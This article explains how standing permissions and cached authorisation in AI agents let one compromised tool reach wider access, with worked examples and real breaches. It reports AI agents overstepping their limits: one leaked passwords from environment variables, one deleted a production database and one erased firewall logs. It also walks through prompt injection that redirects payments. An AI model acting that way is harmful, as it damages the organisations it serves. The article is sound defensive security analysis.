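# Cached authorisation and standing permissions in AI agents: how one compromised component gains wider access, and how to limit it

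## How AI agents receive and use permission

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions that search files, send email, run code or make payments. Most of these actions use a service that requires a valid credential, which may be a password, an API key (a long secret string that identifies a program) or a token (which lets its holder use the service within stated limits). Somebody has to give the agent these credentials, and a person or program has to decide what the agent may do with them.

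Developers commonly simplify how they grant and check an agent's permissions. They may give the agent access at start-up that stays available whether or not the current task needs it, which is a standing permission. Or they may let a program store an earlier "allow" decision and reuse it without checking again, which is cached authorisation. Both keep an agent running smoothly, but they also let anyone who takes over one connected part of the agent use access that nobody granted for that purpose.

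The credentials usually sit in a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents and calls the services behind them. Tool servers commonly follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how agents call tools. The project that maintains MCP reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries when it announced a revision of the standard in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

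### The path of one tool call

Suppose a bookkeeper types a request into an application, asking her company's agent to find a supplier's March invoice in the company's online storage service. In the Model Context Protocol architecture, this application is the host, and its functions include handling the user's authorisation decisions and enforcing consent. At this stage, the bookkeeper acts under her own identity, and the credential is her login to the application.

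The host passes the bookkeeper's sentence to the language model with a list of the available tools. The model returns short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as `search` with the words "March invoice". The model holds no credential and proves no identity. Its output doesn't reliably show whether the call came from her sentence or from a sentence in a document the model read earlier.

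The client, a part of the host that communicates with exactly one tool server, turns that text into a request. If the tool server is remote, the client attaches an access token, which it gets from an authorisation server, a program that typically shows the bookkeeper a consent screen first. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification requires the client to send the token with every web request and the tool server to reject any token issued for a different recipient. The request also contains the client's name and version, but the client fills in those fields itself, so they don't prove which client sent the request.

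The tool server now needs a second credential, because the storage service has its own accounts and rules. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this is a separate token issued by the storage service's authorisation server, and the tool server must not pass on the token it received from the client. Forwarding the client's token would let a caller bypass controls in the tool server, and the storage service's logs could show the wrong source for the request.

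At the last stop, the storage service receives a request only from the tool server. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that such services authenticate and authorise requests using the server's identity alone, without information about the agent or the intent behind the call. The effect depends on the second credential. If it represents the bookkeeper's own storage account, the service can still apply her file permissions. If it is a company-wide key, the service will return any file the company owns, and only the tool server can restrict access.

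Many tool servers run on the user's own machine as local programs, which the client starts and exchanges text with directly. The MCP authorisation rules do not cover these servers, which should instead take their credentials from their environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. Unless someone restricts it, a local server runs with the same privileges as the client. Even for remote servers, authorisation is an optional part of MCP, so a server can conform to the standard without checking whether requests are authorised.

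### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who the caller is, meaning the user, agent or program whose request the tool server is carrying out. Authorisation decides whether that caller may perform a given action on a given object. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates controlled access with an airline, where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights he handles. Both employees can prove who they are, but only the boarding agent is authorised to print the list.

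Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server returns error 401 when a token is missing or invalid, and 403 when the token is valid but its scope is too narrow. A scope is the set of operations and objects that a token or permission covers, such as `files:read`. Scopes are coarse, so a server cannot tell from `files:read` alone whether a particular caller may read the payroll file today. MCP's *Security Best Practices* guide lists it as a common mistake to rely on a token's scopes without further authorisation logic on the server.

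The reverse mistake is to accept something as proof of identity when it isn't. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to remember a shopping cart between requests gives the client a handle, an identifier for that cart. An attacker who guesses or steals the handle could open someone else's cart. The guide therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication, and advises them to tie each handle to the user named in the verified token.

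### Four times to decide

People or programs can decide whether to grant permission at installation, at start-up, at first use or at each request. The later they decide, the more information they have about the action.

When users install a program, they approve it before the agent has a task to use it for. If a local server can be added with one click, the MCP security guide requires the client to show the exact command it will run and wait for explicit approval. The user can judge where the program came from, but not what the agent will later do with it.

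At start-up, the client connects to a remote server, receives a refusal and sends the user to a consent screen. If the refusal names the scopes needed, the client requests those. If it names none, the client requests every scope that the server publishes as supported. Under the specification, that published list is meant to hold only the minimum scopes for basic functions. If a developer has published every scope instead, the client requests them all, and the user can grant them with one click on the consent screen.

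When an agent asks for a permission at first use, the user can judge the request by the specific action that needs it. Suppose the agent holds `files:read` and tries to save a file. The server returns a 403 error that names `files:write`, and the client sends the user back to approve a wider token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls this step-up authorisation. But the MCP specification also has the client request its old scopes along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs elsewhere. The token therefore gains permissions as the agent works, and a write permission that the user granted for one file can still be used on another an hour later.

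Authorising each request separately means checking the caller, the operation, the object and the current conditions. Sending a token with every request does not guarantee that check. A server may confirm only that the token is genuine and unexpired, and so rely on a decision someone made at start-up. The July 2026 revision of MCP helps somewhat, because each request is now self-contained and carries the tool's name in a header, which a gateway in front of the server can read to refuse the call. The arguments remain in the request body, so a gateway that reads only the header can block `delete` altogether but cannot block it only for particular files.

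### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles apply directly to these choices. One is least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the access the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because auditors looking into the misuse of a privilege need to examine only the programs that held it.

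"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which a tool call tends to lose as it passes through the model. Designers should also be sceptical of proposals to gain speed by remembering the result of an authority check. The paper allows such caching on one condition: "If a change in authority occurs, such remembered results must be systematically updated." A tool server that stores an "allow" and cannot learn that someone has withdrawn it fails that condition.

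An agent can satisfy least privilege but violate complete mediation, or the reverse. A tool server that reuses a narrow, read-only permission for every program that contacts it meets the first principle but violates the second. A server that checks a policy before each action has the opposite fault if the policy allows everything. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings of where to look for trouble, and practitioners have since adopted them unevenly. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security work while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

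### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Programs often work with ambient authority, which is permission that comes with the setting a program runs in and applies automatically to whatever it attempts. The program never has to specify which permission it is using or on whose behalf. For example, a local tool server with a storage key in its environment has ambient authority over everything the key opens.

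*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard illustration of the danger, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file there, so the company's engineers gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open that file for writing because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing records.

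The operating system checked the request and correctly found that the compiler was allowed to write to the file. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one applied to a request. A program is called a confused deputy when someone induces it to use authority that they lack. Checking each request therefore gives little protection if the check covers only the permissions of the program in the middle.

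Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive one. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise its use. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the destination, and a user who was not allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

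A tool call resembles the arrangement at Tymshare, in that the model supplies a name, such as a file path or an email address, and the tool server supplies the authority. The Model Context Protocol security guide describes a related case involving a cached decision. Some MCP servers act as a proxy for an outside service and use one fixed identity there for every client. When a user first approves the proxy, the outside service's authorisation server records the consent in a cookie in the user's browser. An attacker can then register a new client with the proxy and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, the browser sends the cookie, the authorisation server skips the consent screen, and the proxy sends a login code to the attacker's address. The cookie thus extends the user's approval for one client to another that the user has never seen. The guide requires such proxies to record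 which clients each user has approved, and to check that record before forwarding anyone to the outside service.

### The gap between check and use

Even a correct decision about the right caller can go out of date. A receptionist might check a contractor's papers at nine in the morning and issue a badge that works until six. If the company ends the contract at noon, the badge still opens doors until six, because the locks check only the badge. Those six hours are the stale window, the time during which withdrawn permission still works because an old decision or token remains in use.

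If a server checks only that an access token is genuine and unexpired, a token withdrawn an hour before it expires can still be used for that hour. This is one reason the Model Context Protocol security rules recommend short-lived access tokens. Short-lived tokens do not settle what should happen to work in progress when access is withdrawn, a problem Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975. If an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, since the owner may have just realised that the file contains sensitive data. But cutting the person off at once may severely disrupt the work.

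Both the permission and the object it covers can change between the check and the action. A client may look up a web address, find that it leads to a harmless public machine, and approve it. An attacker who controls the address can then point it to a machine inside the company's network before the client sends the request. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. One remedy is to save the result of the first lookup and use it for the request.

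### Why developers cache decisions and grant broad access

The oldest reason for caching authorisation decisions is speed. A fresh decision may require a call to another service, which a stored one avoids. Speed is probably the weakest reason for agents, since a language model often takes seconds to choose an action and a permission lookup usually takes a small fraction of that.

Interruptions are a more serious problem. People decline or abandon consent dialogs that list too many scopes, but an agent that requests scopes one at a time keeps interrupting them. To reduce interruptions, the MCP security guide recommends that a server request the scope for the current operation together with related scopes that commonly go with it, even though this grants some extra access. The guide also calls it a mistake to bundle unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts, so each developer has to judge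 which scopes are related. Much of the pressure to request broad access comes from assuming that every permission check requires a prompt. A program can check every request against a policy automatically and prompt a person only for the few actions that need human judgement.

Agents are given broad permissions partly because nobody knows in advance which tools the model will choose. A developer can list the calls an ordinary program makes by reading its code, but an agent selects its calls while it runs. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, notes that an agent's tasks may need additional privileges as new information becomes available. The MCP specification also lets a general-purpose client request all of a server's published scopes when the server gives no guidance, on the grounds that the client lacks the specialist knowledge to choose among them.

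Developers of tool servers commonly store an authorisation decision once they have obtained it because, as Huang and colleagues note, a model cannot be relied on to preserve a user's identity and forward it with each call. Some servers tie the stored decision to a particular caller and request authorisation again when a new caller appears. More often, the researchers report, the decision covers the server and the resource, and any program that can reach the server inherits it. They judged authorisation insecure in 46.4% of the 6,137 servers they measured.

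## How one compromised component gains wider access

Many tool servers share a stored permission with every program that can reach them, so an attacker can gain wider access to an agent system by taking over a minor component. A component is any part that someone could take over separately, such as a tool, a plugin or a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts for part of a job).

A hypothetical purchasing agent can read and edit its company's 10,000 contracts, send email from the purchasing team's address, and approve payments of up to $50,000 each. Its task today is to pay a supplier's $1,200 invoice. To read the invoice, it uses a small plugin that turns PDF files into text. The plugin has no access of its own to contracts, email or money, so the company considers it low-risk.

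### How the attack spreads

The attacker starts by taking over the plugin, perhaps by stealing its publisher's password and releasing an altered version. The company may then install that version automatically. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, MCP servers set to use the latest version of their software fetch new code every time the agent loads.

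At first the attacker can only read the invoices that pass through the plugin and choose what text it returns. But the language model reads that text, so the attacker can add a sentence telling the agent to pay a different account, and the model may follow it as though it came from the user. This is called prompt injection. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes an agent with tools as a deputy that uses its user's privileges. A small deviation from the user's instructions can therefore lead to a data leak or a payment.

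The attacker may also be able to bypass the model. If the plugin runs on the same machine as the payment tool server, it can try to contact that server directly. If the server has stored an "allow" for the agent and doesn't distinguish between callers, it will carry out the plugin's request too. Training a model to ignore suspicious instructions gives some protection against prompt injection, but not against requests the model never sees.

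By either route, a request to pay $50,000 reaches the payment server. The server may check whether the purchasing agent is allowed to approve such a payment, confirm that it is, and release the money. Or it may skip the check because it made one that morning and cached the result.

The attacker can then search for more credentials in everything the agent can read. An employee may have pasted a password into the notes on a contract, or left an API key in a settings file. Agents sometimes expose such secrets with no attacker involved. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables on the computer, which are named settings that often include credentials, and leaked live passwords. The case comes from a single security vendor, NordLayer.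 An attacker could make the same search on purpose. Each credential found this way may give the attacker access to another service, where they can search again.

### Two separate faults

Standing permissions allow too many actions, while cached authorisation reuses an earlier decision for the wrong caller, for the wrong action or at the wrong time. The two problems often occur together.

To distinguish cached authorisation from standing permission, an investigator can ask whether a fresh check would have allowed the harmful request when it was made. Suppose the company's policy lets the purchasing agent approve any payment up to $50,000. A fresh check would have allowed the attacker's payment, so the fault is standing permission. Suppose instead that the finance team withdrew the agent's payment permission at noon, but the attacker's payment went through at 12:20 because the server relied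 on an approval it had cached that morning. A fresh check would have refused the payment, so the fault is cached authorisation.

A stored decision can be misapplied even when no permission has been withdrawn. If the PDF plugin uses an "allow" that the server gave to the agent, it relies on a decision made for a different caller. If the server remembers only that the agent may use the contract store, it may treat permission to read one contract as permission to edit another. A shorter expiry time would not solve either problem, because both can occur within seconds of the original decision.

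Standing permissions also outlast the work that justified them. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports figures from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days, yet they kept their credentials and connections. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts a program when it receives a message, without verifying the sender. Among all agents, 19% used keys that never expired and were stored in the agents' own configurations.

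These are a vendor's figures about its own customers, who may not be typical. Some of the agents run only monthly or quarterly, so not all of the 76% were abandoned. But an agent that runs once a quarter doesn't need its access on most days, and an attacker could use that access on any of those days.

### What six government agencies advise

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) addresses both faults. The centre wrote the guidance with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies explain the risks through short hypothetical scenarios.

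In one scenario, similar to that of the purchasing agent, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust what this agent does. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and can modify contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts. The audit logs record everything under the agent's trusted identity, so the activity looks legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice.

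In another scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on cached authorisation decisions, so it can call sensitive account-management functions that should require a check for each request. The organisation has also done little to separate its agents from one another, so the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

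The support scenario combines both faults. Checking each request would have stopped the attacker only if the policy behind the check refused those account-management functions. The payment scenario is more clearly a case of standing permission, since a fresh check would probably have approved the payments.

An attacker can sometimes exploit broad permissions without compromising a component. The agencies also describe an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, but here the attacker uses an ordinary request instead of a hacked plugin.

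The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a "stale 'allow' decision" if a system evaluates permissions only at start-up. They recommend that organisations verify identity and authorisation for each request while the agent is running, through a centralised policy decision point, which is a service that returns "allow" or "deny" when another program submits an action for approval. They also recommend that agents authenticate with fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. This would make stolen or copied credentials less useful, but it would not have prevented the fraudulent payments in the agencies' scenario, because those requests did come from the trusted agent.

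Their advice on the breadth of access is stricter. It is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their examples of excessive permission include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the hypothetical purchasing agent, because approving payments is sensitive and not low-risk.

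The agencies may be this cautious partly because they were thinking of critical infrastructure and defence, where a failure could threaten national security. The guidance opens with those sectors, although the agencies also address it to government and industry more widely. A small company might reasonably accept more risk with an agent that orders office supplies. However, the two faults work the same way in any organisation, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), contains the same warning about broad access.

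### How to calculate reach

The practical question for anyone securing an agent is how far an attacker could get from a given component. The component's reach is everything an attacker could read, change or trigger after taking it over. It can be much larger than the list of permissions on the component itself, but a security team can work it out with a simple procedure:

1. List every operation open to the component, together with the objects it can perform each one on.
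2. Find every credential that an attacker could read, or get another program to use, with the access on the list. Add the operations and objects which those credentials open.
3. Repeat the second step with the longer list until nothing new appears.

Let R₀ be the starting list, and let C(R) be everything that the credentials available through a list R would open. Each round computes Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ C(Rₙ), where ∪ joins the two lists. The calculation stops when a round adds nothing, so that Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ. It always stops, because an organisation has a finite number of operations and objects to add.

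This way of thinking is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there was "any way that O'Hara could access file X". Answering that means checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the file's permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. Decades later, in *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon studied what they called identity snowball attacks, in which an attacker who compromises one computer on a network uses the privileges of the people logged in to it to attack other computers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, covers a similar measure based on a permission graph, a map of which users and programs can access which resources. Under this measure, an action's impact extends to every resource that the user or program taking it can access.

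People are most likely to miss something in step two, because credentials turn up in documents, logs and settings files as well as in the places meant for them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that agent systems bring together user prompts, company data and the API keys for connected services. A mailbox can also work as a store of credentials, because anyone who can read it can request a password reset for another service and open the emailed link.

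An agent can also gain access through other agents. Help Net Security reported that Arrakis found agents that could pass a task to another agent that runs under its own credentials. The first agent receives the result without holding the permission itself, so a review of only its stored credentials would miss this access.

The list of operations should include more than reading. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished between the unauthorised release of information, its unauthorised modification, and the unauthorised denial of its use. An agent that can only read files may leak them, but one that can delete or lock them can stop a company from working even if no data is leaked.

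Security teams need to repeat the calculation when permissions change, because a new grant can make an old component dangerous. Hardy noted that the Tymshare compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra licence. To foresee the problem, they would have had to examine every case in which the compiler wrote to a file.

Reach measures what an attacker could access if every step succeeded, not how likely that is. In practice, a model may ignore an injected instruction, or an employee may notice a strange email. The calculation can also underestimate reach, because it covers permissions and known credentials but not undiscovered software flaws.

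### The reach of the purchasing agent

The table applies the procedure to the invented agent, starting from the PDF plugin. It assumes that an employee once pasted the password for the company's supplier portal into a contract.

| Round | What the attacker uses | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The plugin's own access | Reading the invoices that the agent sends it, and returning any text to the agent |
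| 1 | The agent's permissions, through prompt injection | Reading and editing 10,000 contracts, sending email from the team's address, approving payments of up to $50,000 |
| 2 | The portal password in a contract | Viewing and changing suppliers' contact and bank details |
| 3 | Nothing new | The calculation ends |

The plugin that looked harmless on its own can give an attacker access to every contract, the payment system and a service that the agent was never connected to. Removing the password from the contract would prevent the second round but not the first, where most of the money is.

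Suppose the payment system accepts up to 60 approvals an hour from the agent. At $50,000 each, an attacker could approve $3 million an hour, which is 2,500 times the single $1,200 payment the task requires. The agent can also edit 10,000 contracts when it only has to read one, and it can send email, which the task doesn't require.

These figures are limits on what the agent may do, and an actual loss could be smaller. The company might have less than $3 million in the account, or its bank might hold unusual payments for review. But those protections lie outside the agent's permissions, so someone assessing the agent should confirm they exist before counting on them.

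In this example, broad permission allows each payment to be larger, while a reused decision can give the attacker more time to make payments. Suppose the finance team notices the attack after 20 minutes and immediately withdraws the agent's permission, but the payment server keeps using its stored "allow" for another 30 minutes. At one payment a minute, the attacker can make 50 payments, worth $2.5 million in total. The next table compares this loss with the loss if the company corrects one or both of these faults.

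| | Server reuses an old "allow" | Server makes a fresh check of each payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent may approve any payment up to $50,000 | 50 payments, $2.5 million | 20 payments, $1 million |
| Agent may pay only the $1,200 invoice | 50 payments, $60,000 | 1 payment, $1,200 |

With fresh checks but broad permission, the attacker has to stop when the finance team withdraws access, but by then has approved $1 million. If the permission is narrow but the server reuses an earlier decision, the attacker can pay the same invoice repeatedly, because the server never checks whether it is already paid. The possible loss falls to the value of the task only when both problems are corrected. Narrowing the permission saves more than fresh checks here, but that depends on the invented numbers. If the finance team had noticed after one minute, fresh checks alone would have cut the loss from 31 payments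 to one.

### When harmless tools combine

Even the remaining $1,200 could go to the wrong person. Suppose the payment system sends money to the bank account listed in the supplier's contract. An attacker can have the agent change the account number in the contract and then pay the genuine invoice. The company allows the agent to edit contracts and to pay this invoice, and the amount and supplier's name are correct, but doing the two actions in that order diverts the payment.

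*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this semantic privilege escalation. An agent makes a series of tool calls, each of them authorised, whose combined effect goes beyond what the authorisation was meant to cover. This requires no software flaw, and a system that checks each call separately cannot detect it. A program can detect the escalation only if someone has recorded the task's intended scope. For the purchasing agent, a rule against changing bank details while paying an invoice would be enough to catch this theft.

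Combinations of tools can expose data as well as money. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a simple case in which an agent has a file reader and an email sender. Companies have good reasons to give an agent either tool, but an agent with both can send a confidential file to anyone. Removing the email tool may not be enough, because the agent might still write the data to a log that the attacker reads later, or encode it in a web address and then visit that address.

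Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills (written instructions that an agent loads for a particular job) in 2026. According to Help Net Security, half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally could also take in untrusted content and reach sensitive data. An attacker who plants instructions in that content could use a single such server to leak the data.

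This kind of leak is one of five dangerous patterns that Noma identified. In another, an attacker plants instructions in records that the company trusts, such as its customer database, and the agent may treat them as authoritative. If an agent takes in untrusted content and can run any code, an attacker may be able to take control of the user's machine. An agent with broad permissions and little supervision can destroy data by mistake. If someone with inside access alters the long-term memory of an agent that handles payments, the agent could make small recurring transfers that look routine.

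*The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that Noma, which has a commercial interest in the result, found high-risk capabilities in 76% of the MCP servers that organisations used, and that 60% of servers could change state or data. These figures measure what the tools can do, not whether anyone could exploit them. A calendar tool, for example, has to change data to book a meeting.

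*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) gives a lower figure for a narrower question. It covers attacks in which one tool brings in malicious instructions, another collects private data and a third sends the data out. Of the MCP servers it studied, 27.2% had at least one tool that an attacker could exploit for some part of this chain. Nearly every category of server included all three abilities, but email and messaging servers ranked highest for sending data out, and software development and testing servers ranked highest for collecting it. An attacker can therefore build the chain from several servers even if no single server has all the parts, so a company that reviews its servers one at a time could approve every one and still be exposed.

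Meta has proposed the "Agents Rule of Two", a rule of thumb for avoiding the worst combinations, under which an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it accesses sensitive data, and it changes things or communicates externally. Security Boulevard reports Noma's objection that two can be enough for a disaster. In one of Noma's examples, from July 2025, an attacker planted instructions in a coding extension for an agent to wipe files and cloud resources. No data theft was involved. The objection is fair for destructive attacks, since an attacker can delete data without reading it first. Noma's other example, an agent that deleted a company's database by mistake, is weaker evidence because the rule is meant to limit prompt injection.

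The Rule of Two still helps prevent leaks, because it breaks the path from a malicious document to private data to an outside address. But it doesn't account for how much an agent can do with the properties it keeps. An agent that reads invoices from strangers and approves payments, but cannot access confidential records, would satisfy the rule and could still approve $3 million an hour.

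## Breaches that spread through standing access

In real breaches, attackers have moved between services much as they could in the purchasing-agent example. In August 2025, someone stole the tokens that connected an AI chatbot to the customer records of hundreds of companies. In 2026, an attacker entered Vercel, a company that hosts websites, through an employee's connection to an AI product. Another attacker broke into Composio, which stores credentials for other companies' agents.

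At Salesloft, which owns the chatbot, and at Vercel, the attackers used stolen tokens directly, so their requests didn't pass through a language model that could have refused them. Researchers testing GitHub's agents in July 2026 instead manipulated the agent itself. At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, an agent deleted the production database with no attacker involved. All five cases involve standing permission, and none clearly shows cached authorisation.

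### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Salesloft's Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites for visitors to contact them. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, by giving it an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise one service to act in another without sharing a password. Salesloft kept these tokens in Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

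The attacker began with Salesloft's GitHub account, which they had access to between March and June 2025. They downloaded code and searched for secrets, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and published the findings on its *Trust Center*.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens to export large volumes of data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). The attacker also had refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, so short-lived access tokens alone would probably not have ended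 the access sooner.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed account. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and listed the kinds of records it held. Over the next few days, the attacker counted records and studied how the support team worked. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Few security teams could respond that quickly, so Cloudflare's best chance to stop the theft was to notice the earlier exploration. Cloudflare heard about the breach on 23 August, three days after the tokens stopped working.

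Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. Larsen and colleagues judged that the attacker's main aim was to collect such credentials, including AWS keys and passwords. An estimate of the attacker's access that covered only Salesforce would have left out the other services these credentials could open.

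A different control could have interrupted each step:

| Step in the attack | Control that would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|
| From Salesloft's code to Drift's cloud environment | Probably keeping credentials out of code and environment variables |
| From the cloud environment to customers' tokens | Encrypting each customer's tokens with a separate key held elsewhere |
| From a token to a customer's Salesforce account | Accepting the token only from Drift's own network addresses |
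| From a Salesforce login to every support case | Limiting the token to records the chatbot uses |
| From support cases to other services | Removing credentials that customers had pasted into cases |

Okta, which sells identity-management software, also used Drift, and the attacker tried a stolen token against its Salesforce account. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, the attempts failed because the company already accepted connections only from approved network addresses. CyberScoop reports that many companies skip this control because they have to set it up by hand, with information from every supplier. Okta has a commercial interest in publicising its success, but the comparison with Cloudflare is useful because the same campaign had different results at the two companies.

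Narrow permissions also limited part of the theft. The attacker took tokens for Drift Email, a related integration, and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues found that these tokens worked only for accounts someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the attacker could not use them to read anyone else's mail at the company.

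### Vercel and a retired AI product

The Vercel breach began at Context.ai, whose AI Office Suite let users connect AI agents to their other applications. Context.ai had deprecated the product, but its cloud environment still held users' tokens, according to Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai, and the OAuth Hoarding Problem* (2026). One of those tokens gave access to a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.

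Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai around February 2026. Arcade, which sells agent software, wrote in April that Context.ai had not disclosed how the attacker entered its cloud environment, so the malware explanation may be incomplete.

Context.ai detected and blocked the attacker in March. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that the company later learned the attacker had probably copied users' tokens and had used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Blocking the attacker at Context.ai did not revoke the copied tokens. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, so the stolen token may have worked for several weeks.

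Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, and a review of its official suppliers might not have revealed its link to Context.ai. According to Vega's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026), the attacker needed no new consent because the employee's earlier grant was still valid. The attacker took over the employee's account, moved into Vercel's internal systems and read environment variables from some customers' projects.

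By 24 April, Vercel said that the attacker had exposed "non-sensitive" variables, and that it had no evidence of access to sensitive ones or of tampering with its published software packages (VPN Central, *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*, 2026). "Non-sensitive" here means only that nobody had marked the variable as sensitive. Vega explains that someone inside the system could list any such variable, so the attacker could have read a database password that a customer had stored without marking it.

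Vercel (2026) later found a small number of additional accounts compromised in the incident, and others with signs of compromise that it considered unrelated. Someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered to sell the stolen data for $2 million, but this claim is weak evidence of how much data the attacker took.

Context.ai could have prevented the theft of the employee's token by revoking and deleting users' tokens when it retired the product. Vercel could have required an administrator's approval before an employee connected an outside application to a work account. Treating every environment variable as sensitive by default would have limited what the attacker could read, even after the employee's account was compromised.

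### Composio's store of credentials

Composio runs a platform that connects agents to outside applications and stores the credentials for those connections. In May 2026 an attacker entered its systems through an internal agentic tool that monitored infrastructure and reported failing connections. According to Composio (2026), the attacker used this tool to gain access to an automated system that repairs connections. The attacker eventually ran code in the environment where Composio carries out tool calls.

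A monitoring tool has to read error reports, but it rarely needs to change the systems it monitors. If the attacker relied on the tool's permissions, read-only access would have stopped the attack before it reached the repair system. Requiring separate approval for new tools could have blocked a later step, when the attacker registered malicious tools as a step towards running code.

The attacker obtained credentials for 5,001 GitHub connections and about 40 connections to other services, many of them Composio's own test accounts. Composio put the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it held roughly 1.7 million. The percentage is low partly because one company had collected so many credentials. One leaked GitHub token also gave access to Composio's production code.

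The attacker probably reached a cache containing another 5,241 API keys. The cache stored credentials, not "allow" decisions, so this part of the breach is not evidence of cached authorisation. An attacker with one of these keys could make new requests, and even a server that checked every request might accept them.

Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity from a period of about eight hours on 21 May. The API keys may have worked for longer, because Composio did not start revoking those it considered most exposed until 23 May. For just under 5% of connections, Composio could not revoke access itself, so the owners had to withdraw it at the outside service.

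Companies that relied on Composio had to wait for it to work out which credentials had leaked. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) records that on the night of 21 May, Composio reported the theft of GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of Hyperagent's customers. Hatz AI, another Composio customer, at first understood that the breach had not affected it. Late on 23 May, Composio advised all its users to replace their keys and reset their connections, and Hatz turned off its Composio integrations, as Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* explains. Composio was still investigating what data the attacker had read.

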